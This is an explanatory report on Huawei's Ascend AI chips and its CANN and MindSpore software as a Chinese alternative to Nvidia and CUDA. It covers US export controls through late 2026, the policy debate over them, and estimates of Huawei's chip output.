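# Huawei's Ascend chips and the CANN and MindSpore software: China's attempt to replace Nvidia under US export controls

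## What the Ascend stack is and how export controls shaped it

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, sells a complete AI stack, meaning the chips and layers of software needed to build and run artificial intelligence. Its Ascend chips are the bottom layer. CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) turns programs into instructions the chips can execute, and MindSpore, the layer above it, is a framework in which developers write and train AI models. Huawei offers this stack as a replacement for the one from Nvidia, the American company whose chips and CUDA software most AI developers use. US export controls prevent buyers in China from legally obtaining Nvidia's best products, and Huawei has become the main domestic alternative.

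Training builds an AI model from data by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights. Inference runs the finished model. In a language model, inference has two stages that place different demands on the chip. The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once and takes a great deal of arithmetic. The second, decode, generates the answer one word or word fragment at a time. Each decode step needs little arithmetic, but the chip has to fetch weights from memory again, so memory speed limits how fast the model can answer. Leading AI chips therefore depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and mount beside the processor.

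### From chip to framework

Huawei calls an Ascend chip a neural processing unit (NPU), meaning a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of that arithmetic follows one pattern, in which a layer of the network multiplies a list of inputs *x* by a table of weights *W*, adds a list of constants *b*, and applies a simple function *f* to each number in the result, giving *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The multiplication is by far the largest part of the computation.

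The chip's layout follows from this. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, describes the 2024 version of the Ascend 910 as two identical pieces of silicon in one package, sharing eight stacks of memory. Each piece has 24 "cube" cores, which multiply tables of numbers, and 48 vector cores, which handle element-by-element steps such as *f*. In the design that Huawei presented in 2019, one cube core multiplies two 16-by-16 tables in a single clock cycle, which takes 4,096 multiplications and additions. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) split the work in a similar way between tensor cores and general-purpose CUDA cores.

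The largest models do not fit on one chip, so Huawei links hundreds or thousands of Ascend chips to work as one machine, which it calls a SuperPoD. Zuo and colleagues describe a system that joins 384 NPUs and 192 conventional processors through a network called Unified Bus. They report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth inside a server.

CANN does for these chips what CUDA does for Nvidia's. Its driver connects the operating system to the hardware, and its runtime loads models, allocates memory and starts each piece of work. Its libraries contain operators, which are tuned routines for common steps such as multiplying matrices. Developers can write any missing operators in the Ascend C language. A separate communication library moves data between chips when many of them work on the same job.

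CANN also includes a compiler, the graph engine, which takes the whole model as a graph of connected operations and looks for optimizations across operators. For example, if a model multiplies, then adds, then applies *f*, a naive program writes the result of each of the first two steps to memory and reads it back for the next step. The compiler can fuse the three steps into one operator and keep the intermediate results on the chip.

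| Layer | Huawei | Nvidia counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Ascend NPU (cube and vector cores) | GPU (tensor and CUDA cores) |
| Links between chips | Unified Bus | NVLink |
| Driver and runtime | Ascend driver, CANN runtime | Nvidia driver, CUDA runtime |
| Language for new operators | Ascend C | CUDA C++ |
| Tuned operators | CANN operator package | cuDNN, cuBLAS |
| Communication library | HCCL | NCCL |
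| Graph compiler | CANN graph engine | TensorRT (nearest match, for inference) |
| Framework | MindSpore, or PyTorch through torch_npu | PyTorch, with built-in CUDA support |

The bottom row shows the layer most developers see. Most of them use PyTorch, a framework that began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation with many corporate members. MindSpore is Huawei's open-source counterpart, designed around Ascend from the start. Developers who prefer to stay with PyTorch can install torch_npu, an adapter that passes PyTorch's operations to CANN instead of CUDA.

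A third route, the ONNX file format, avoids the choice of framework. McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, compares ONNX to a PDF for AI models. A team can train a model on Nvidia chips, export it, and run it on Ascend. Some operations do not export cleanly, and ONNX helps only with inference, but it gives Huawei a way to sell to companies that still train on Nvidia hardware.

### Why CUDA is hard to leave

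Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, when graphics chips were mainly for video games, so that scientists could run general calculations on them. According to McMahon, Nvidia had difficulty at the start because developers would not write software for hardware that few people owned, and customers would not buy hardware without software. Nvidia already had millions of gaming cards in people's computers, so it made CUDA run on those, gave the software away, and sent engineers to help researchers adapt their algorithms. In 2012 researchers used CUDA and Nvidia GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning.

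The same loop now works in Nvidia's favour. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of installed computing capacity. (Analysts usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022.) Developers tune their code for the most widely used chips, and the growing stock of code tuned for Nvidia hardware gives the next developer a reason to choose Nvidia too. Bruegel puts Nvidia's margin on chips at 70% to 80%, which suggests that customers will pay a lot to avoid the alternatives. Amazon, Google and Meta have had the money and engineers to design their own AI chips, but according to Bruegel they still largely rely on PyTorch and CUDA for broad adoption.

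CUDA runs only on Nvidia GPUs, so developers who move to Ascend have to rewrite the routines they wrote for it. A CUDA routine describes what each of thousands of parallel threads should do. An Ascend C routine typically copies a block of data into the chip's small internal memory, computes on it and copies the result out, and the programmer has to plan those movements. A line-by-line translation may run, but it will seldom run fast, so developers have to redesign the routine and tune it again. They also can't rely on nearly two decades of CUDA forum posts in which other people solved the same problems.

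Someone who runs a standard model in plain PyTorch does not work with CUDA directly, so the torch_npu adapter can reduce the move to Ascend to a few changed lines. But a leading lab that has written its own CUDA routines for speed has to redo much of that work. The adapter is also kept outside PyTorch's main code, so PyTorch's developers do not automatically test their changes against it. A Huawei engineer acknowledged at a 2024 meeting in Shanghai that devices supported this way often have stability problems. Zuo and colleagues call porting to CANN "almost friction-free", but that is Huawei's description of its own product.

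### US export controls, 2019 to 2026

Huawei started developing the Ascend stack before the US imposed export controls on the company. In October 2018 it announced two chips, the Ascend 310 for low-power devices and the Ascend 910 for data centres, and presented the CANN and MindSpore software as parts of the same plan. The 910 went on sale in August 2019. Huawei designed it, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker, manufactured it on a 7-nanometre node. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number usually means denser transistors.

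In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List, citing alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell to Huawei. TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips because the rule mostly didn't cover chips made in Taiwan.

BIS closed that gap in May 2020 by extending its "foreign direct product" rule to chips that Huawei designs and that a foreign factory makes with American technology or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory in the world uses such technology or equipment. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Production of Ascend chips later moved to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which BIS added to the Entity List in December 2020.

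The next controls, in October 2022, applied to China as a whole. BIS required licences for chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, which kept the computing performance but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-speed test and relied on a score called total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The main limit was 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800.

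Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 on the limit's measure of arithmetic performance. The limit didn't cover memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. This made the H20 good for decode, the stage of inference when a model generates its output token by token, although it was poor for training.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including HBM made abroad with American technology, so Chinese chip designers could no longer freely buy the memory their processors depended on.

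These measures both hurt and helped Ascend. The 2020 rules cut Huawei off from its best manufacturer, and the 2024 rules cut it off from its best source of memory. The 2022 and 2023 rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Nvidia went on selling weaker versions there, but every Chinese AI company now had a reason to consider Ascend, which it could previously ignore. Bruegel describes the result as a captive market, which Chinese state incentives reinforce. In 2018, before these controls, Ascend was one company's entry into a growing business. By 2023, the controls had made it China's leading candidate to replace Nvidia.

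In May 2025 BIS issued guidance warning that anyone who used the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without authorisation risked breaking US law. It reasoned that Huawei had probably obtained the chips in violation of the 2020 rule. The first announcement applied the warning to use "anywhere in the world", and Commerce soon removed those words. The guidance created no new prohibition, but it made using Ascend legally risky for any company outside China with American business to protect.

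US policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed direction more than once. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how it reversed that decision three months later. In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. BIS followed in January 2026 with a rule allowing licences case by case, even though the H200 scored more than three times the US limit. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

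In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then much of the resistance came from China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was understood to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

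Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 24 September 2026. The summit launched a bilateral dialogue on AI but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

Eight weeks later, Washington alone made the largest change, when BIS (2026) announced a rule against "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which the existing rules on physical shipments did not prevent. The announcement came within days of the mid-November resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out such capacity. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and the company says it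 complies with all applicable laws.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms, which took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s.
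- Data centres already providing that much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for qualifying US companies.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-centre chip. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have AI chips made abroad through an intermediary.

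An exemption covers systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). It could matter a good deal, since some of China's largest buyers of computing power are in those businesses.

Nvidia then withdrew from the China trade that was still legal. In the third quarter it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecasts no longer included any such sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that shipments have stopped.

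At the start of December 2026, US rules still allow H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia is not selling any there. Its newer Blackwell chips remain banned, and Congress is close to writing that ban into law for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Huawei's own access to foreign factories and memory is still restricted. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips was still unresolved. They expect to meet once more in Miami in December, and the US-China trade truce runs out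 on 10 January 2027.

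## Why Beijing and Huawei want a domestic stack, and the dispute over export controls

By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both restricting Nvidia's business in China. The US government wants to keep the best American chips from Chinese companies, while China's aim is for those companies to stop needing them. Americans who follow the subject disagree about whether US export controls slow that effort or speed it up.

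### The case for self-reliance

Xi Jinping set out Beijing's position on 25 April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. The Politburo had held only one earlier session on AI, in October 2018, the month Huawei announced its first Ascend chips. Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports that Xi called for a concentrated effort on "high-end microchips and foundational software" to build a system of AI hardware and software that is "autonomously controllable", which in Chinese policy language means free of foreign control. Xi conceded that China had gaps to close and named tax policy and government procurement among the tools for closing them. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, described the speech as more bad news for Nvidia.

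There are security, industrial and national arguments for this policy, and they don't all imply the same requirements for Huawei.

The security argument is that no foreign government should be able to cut off China's computing power. Nvidia's H20 chip illustrates the risk. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from it in 2024, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. Then Washington halted sales for three months. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that Chinese officials concluded that Washington could also cut off the H200 if Chinese companies came to rely on it. On this argument, Huawei's chips only have to be good enough and available in sufficient numbers, even if they don't match Nvidia's.

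The industrial argument for a domestic stack is that most of the economic value in AI hardware goes to whoever controls chip design and the software on top of it, as Bruegel notes. Brookings compares Beijing's approach to its treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s China refused them licences for domestic payments, although their networks were better than the local one, UnionPay. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in China in 2024, and by then UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals. The comparison is useful but too favourable to Beijing, because Huawei, unlike UnionPay, needs machines and components that foreign governments can withhold.

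In the national argument, Huawei is proof that China can succeed without Western technology, a view Fortune (2025) found among observers inside and outside the country. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has been wary of this view. He said in a front-page interview in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, on 10 June 2025 that the US had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind. But he also used the Party's vocabulary, saying that a unified Chinese market would "certainly break through all blockades to achieve great rejuvenation".

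### Huawei's plan for working with older factories

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has given the clearest account of how the company means to do this. In a keynote on 18 September 2025, Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, repeated five points first made a year earlier:

1. AI can keep advancing only if the supply of computing power is sustainable.
2. Mainland China will lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time".
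3. A sustainable supply therefore has to come from the nodes that China can actually get.
4. AI is now the main source of demand for computing power, and this is changing how engineers design computing systems.
5. Huawei's strategy is to create a new architecture and build SuperPoDs, and larger clusters of them, to meet that demand over the long term.

Xu accepts the manufacturing lag and looks for improvement elsewhere. A company that can't get a better chip can use more chips and speed up the links between them. Huawei has three decades of experience in telecommunications networks, so the links are a sensible place for it to compete. But each system then needs more electricity and more chips from the same limited factories. Bruegel cites estimates that Huawei's approach uses two to four times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same output.

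Ren made the same case in the People's Daily interview. In Schneider's (2025) translation, *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, Ren says that Huawei uses "mathematics to compensate for physics" and clusters to compensate for single chips. He later calls worries about chips unnecessary, which Schneider notes seems inconsistent with the admission of being a generation behind. The two statements are compatible if Huawei can get enough chips to fill the clusters, which is disputed. Schneider also warns against taking Ren's modesty at face value, since Beijing and Huawei have a reason to understate their strength. They would like Washington to think that relaxing its controls on chipmaking inputs would be a small concession.

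Ren was more confident about software, saying that nobody could strangle it because it consists of mathematics and code. He is right about supply, since Huawei can write CANN without anyone's permission. But developers stay with CUDA out of habit and because their existing code is written for it.

Huawei's business model is also close to Nvidia's. Xu said the company would make its money from AI hardware and promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025.

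### What the Chinese state does

Beijing's most direct measure has been to discourage companies from buying Nvidia chips, mostly through unpublished instructions. One public step came on 31 July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, when China's internet regulator announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied the allegation. According to Brookings, the authorities told Chinese AI companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it. The H200 then met the same resistance. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had sold them none by mid-May 2026.

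Outside analysts interpret these refusals differently. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, is a leading defender of the controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he called the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Brookings sees it as a settled decision to do without American suppliers, and said in June 2026 that US companies had "exactly zero market share".

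Neither reading has held up well. The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, yet Beijing kept it out for months after President Trump approved it. The zero lasted only until the first H200 deliveries in August. Beijing may be rationing Nvidia chips to a few large companies while keeping most domestic demand for Huawei and other Chinese designers. Officials may also disagree among themselves. Feith (2026) suggested in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that some in Beijing want to force AI labs onto Huawei's chips while others are holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

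The state also makes domestic chips cheaper to use and, in some places, compulsory. The funds below are a matter of official record, while the other measures are known from news reports:

- Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.
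- The Financial Times reported the same month that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on domestic chips.
- In May 2024 China registered the third phase of its national chip investment fund, with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A separate AI fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. Both invest across their industries, so only part of the money could help Ascend.

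The electricity discounts suit Xu's plan because they offset the main running cost of using many weaker chips. China can afford them more easily than most countries. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to Brookings.

DeepSeek looks like the AI company most willing to adopt Ascend. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia hardware.

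Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have more reason to hold back from buying Ascend chips. Huawei competes with all three in cloud computing and AI, and they would rather not depend on a rival for chips, so some are designing their own. Schneider cites a report in The Information that, after the Commerce Department's warning of May 2025, executives at ByteDance and Tencent feared that adopting Ascend would draw US scrutiny. One Chinese data-centre company dropped even a small order. A good part of the domestic demand for Huawei's chips therefore comes from customers who would buy Nvidia's if both governments let them.

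### The case against the controls

Jensen Huang is the best-known critic of the controls and has an obvious interest in the matter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that he returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after resigning. He was soon defending his criticism of the controls before Congress.

The argument against the export controls is that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody, and if Nvidia can't sell to them, Huawei will get the revenue. Huawei would also get the engineers who find the faults in its software and write code for its chips. Both would help it improve and then compete with American companies in other countries. On a 2025 earnings call quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Huang described China's $50 billion AI market as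 "effectively closed to U.S. industry" and said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only strengthen them abroad.

In May 2026 Huang went further, telling CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei. eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he presented this as a direct result of US export controls. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* quotes him describing Huawei and other Chinese companies as "flourishing in our absence".

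Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. He does not ask for unlimited sales, and said the United States should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else.

Analysts with no commercial stake in chip sales have reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips pushes it to develop its own more effectively. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a "whole-of-nation effort" in response to the controls. Huawei's recovery is their best evidence. Three years after losing TSMC as its manufacturer, it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

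Some critics oppose only part of the policy. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objects to blanket bans on chips but supports restrictions on the machines that make them, which it considers far more effective.

At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang's claims also conflict with each other, because if China already has all the chips it needs, selling it more will hardly make it dependent on Nvidia.

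Feith, a former National Security Council official, adds that Beijing sought self-reliance long before the chip controls. China came to dominate or master solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. This history is a good reason to doubt that Nvidia sales would make Beijing give up, but it is less convincing about Chinese companies, since the controls did bring Huawei customers.

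Lifting the controls now might not win those customers back, because Beijing has restrictions of its own. Brookings, which opposes the controls, thinks American companies have already lost the Chinese market for good.

### The case for the controls

McGuire spent a decade at the State Department and worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. McGuire argues that China has much less computing power than the United States but is level or ahead in the other ingredients of AI: data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. On this view, restrictions can do the most when they target chips.

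Besides banning China from buying chips, the controls limit its supply in two ways. The first is by restricting manufacturing tools. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The US and the Netherlands have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so SMIC has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. McGuire argues that this has left SMIC stuck at 7 nanometres, a node Nvidia last used for an AI chip released in 2020.

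Memory is the other limit, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can't sell Chinese chipmakers their latest HBM. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could get far more processors in 2025 than it had memory to complete. Huawei has responded by designing its own memory for the Ascend 950 series but has given few details about production.

McGuire concludes from this that Huawei is falling further behind. McGuire compared the two companies' published plans and calculated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

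The argument about a captive market is somewhat weaker if Huawei is short of chips, because Huawei can then sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Nvidia's chips would add to China's computing power without taking many sales from Huawei. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Feith argues that loosening the controls would "subsidize" China's domestic industry rather than prevent it from developing, because Chinese companies would use the chips to train better models and build stronger cloud businesses.

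Still, Huawei benefits from Nvidia's absence even when its own chips are sold out. The Straits Times reported in September that Huawei had raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. That increase would have been harder to make if Nvidia's H200s were freely on sale. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips also have to learn CANN, even when Ascend chips are scarce.

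The defenders admit that the controls have gaps. Feith complains that Japanese and Dutch suppliers still sell China large amounts of chipmaking equipment, and that American companies do too by shipping from other countries. Feith also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. Smuggling on that scale weakens the claim that the controls have denied China Nvidia's chips, but it also suggests that Chinese buyers do not consider Ascend an adequate substitute.

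McGuire and Feith want a stricter policy than the one in force. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion machines, the best lithography tools the company can still sell there. The camps nearly agree on chipmaking tools, since ITIF also wants tight limits on them, and disagree mainly about finished chips.

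### Chip supply and software

Much of that dispute depends on two factual questions, one of which is whether Huawei can make enough competitive chips. McGuire says that China is desperately short of computing power, while Huang says that it has all it needs. If McGuire is right, each Nvidia chip kept out of China leaves a gap that Huawei cannot fill for years. If Huang is right, Nvidia loses a large market and the controls do little to limit China's computing power.

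The other question is whether developers will leave CUDA. Huang warned about losing a platform, and a captive market becomes a platform only if people write their new software for it. As long as Chinese labs train on Nvidia chips and use Ascend mainly to run the finished models, they still depend on CUDA for the work that matters most. Once they have moved their training code to CANN, they would have little reason to move it back, even if Washington and Beijing both dropped their restrictions.

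The two answers could also conflict. Huawei might win over China's developers while it is still short of chips. The controls would then have protected America's lead in computing power for some years but also ended Nvidia's hold on Chinese software.

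## Whether Huawei can make enough competitive chips

Evidence from late 2026 supports McGuire more than Huang on chip supply. Huawei cannot meet demand in China, and the most detailed outside estimate puts its 2026 output of computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei argues that individual chips matter less than the machines built from thousands of them, and that its chips are improving faster than it promised.

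### The Ascend 950 and its successors

Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, where memory speed matters less, so it has cheaper, slower memory. The 950DT is for decode and training, and has memory two and a half times as fast.

Xu presented both kinds of memory as Huawei's own forms of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. If so, making two versions also saves Huawei's scarce HBM for the work that needs it most.

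In 2025 Huawei planned a single successor, the 960, for the last quarter of 2027. On 17 September 2026 another of its rotating chairmen, Wang Tao (also known as David Wang), announced two versions instead. According to *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地*, e-works' account of the keynote, the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early.

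The table combines the 2025 plan for the 950 series, from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, with the newer figures for later chips in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Chips calculate faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, but less precisely.

| Chip | Planned date | Petaflops, 8-bit | Petaflops, 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
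|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |

The only improvement on the 2025 plan is in 4-bit arithmetic. The 960PR has twice the 4-bit speed that Huawei promised for the 960. The 970's 4-bit target has risen from 8 petaflops to 14, but its 8-bit target has fallen from 4 petaflops to 3.6.

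The first 950 product fell short of Huawei's roadmap, which listed 2 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic and 128 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reports that the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, has 1.56 petaflops and up to 112 GB.

### What SuperPoDs can make up for

Many large language models now use a "mixture of experts" design. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and each token (a word or word fragment) passes through only a few of them. On a small machine, every chip has to hold many experts and keep reading their weights from its own memory. A machine with hundreds of chips can put one expert on each piece of silicon, so the chips read weights in parallel and each reads less. But the chips then have to exchange data at every layer, which is why Huawei puts so much effort into the links between them.

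Zuo and colleagues tested this on CloudMatrix384, the system of 384 Ascend 910C NPUs described earlier. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight model, and spread its experts over 320 silicon dies for decode. Each NPU processed 6,688 tokens per second in prefill and generated 1,943 per second in decode. Relative to each chip's peak arithmetic speed, both results beat published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. This comparison measures how busy the software keeps the chips, rather than how fast they are, and Huawei's own engineers made it. Customers seem satisfied enough to keep buying. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that, by Huawei's count, more than 1,000 910C SuperPoDs are in use, up from about 300 a year earlier.

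The next machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is far larger. It links up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, which take up 1,000 square metres. Xu said that it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144 system and 6.7 times the computing power. Those figures imply that each Nvidia processor has about 8.5 times the computing power of a 950DT, and that each Nvidia package, which contains two processors, has about 17 times.

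Huawei's Atlas 950 takes up far more floor space than Nvidia hardware with similar computing power. According to Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, the Atlas 950 needs 160 cabinets to deliver 16,000 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia delivers 18,000 with five.

Wang argued in the keynote that larger systems waste less time on communication, which Huawei says takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of conventional servers. Huawei's engineers simulated a cluster of 100,000 chips and found that SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips used 2.75 times as much of the chips' peak computing capacity as eight-chip servers did. But eight-chip servers are a weak baseline, because Nvidia already sells racks of 72 chips.

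Huawei has designed a SuperPoD of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips with new optical links. e-works reports that 5,500 of Huawei's new optical units replace 48,000 standard ones, saving more than 550 kilowatts and doubling the time the system runs between failures. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Huawei can join such machines into clusters of up to 512,000 NPUs.

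The investment bank Morgan Stanley finds this strategy persuasive. Its analyst Charlie Chan wrote that "the effective gap is narrowing" through advanced packaging, optical networks and the joint design of hardware and software, according to The Straits Times.

Chan may be right, but Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to confirm it for the largest machines. Xu said the Atlas 950 has a total bandwidth of 16.3 petabytes per second, which is roughly its 8,192 chips multiplied by the 2 terabytes per second that each can exchange with the network. As Epoch AI points out, you can't infer how fast data reaches a distant chip from how fast a chip can put data into the network.

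The Atlas 950 has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the machine, so messages between groups share links and may have to queue. Judging how much this slows the machine requires its bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half can send data to the other. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, all the chips can send at full speed at once, but bandwidth falls to a ninth when data leaves the rack. Huawei's design could therefore do well on jobs too big for one rack if its software keeps most of the traffic local.

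### Epoch AI's estimate of total output

Even an excellent SuperPoD adds nothing to the number of chips Huawei can make. To estimate that number for 2026, Epoch AI started from memory. It listed each source of memory open to Huawei, matched it to the chip it would fit, and worked out how many chips it could complete:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, with memory that is not HBM
- 430,000 of the older 910C, mostly with foreign HBM from a stockpile
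- 240,000 of the 950DT, with HBM from the Chinese manufacturers CXMT and XMC
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with smuggled HBM

The total is 1.5 million chips, the same number the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected. Epoch AI converted the chips into H100-equivalents based on their arithmetic speed. Either version of the 950 is worth about half an H100, so 1.07 million of them make roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents. The 910C is worth about 0.79 of an H100, which adds 340,000 and brings Huawei's total to 880,000.

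Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have, on average, nearly four times the computing power of an H100, so together they equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's output equals 0.88 million H100s, or 3.8% of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip has nearly seven times the computing power of Huawei's.

The estimate of smuggled HBM is the least reliable input, and Epoch AI calls it "highly speculative". Epoch AI counted unusually high revenue at two Samsung memory distributors that allegedly supply China as sales of smuggled HBM. It then assumed that the memory sold for $15 per gigabyte and that 80% of it went to Huawei. Any of these assumptions could be badly wrong.

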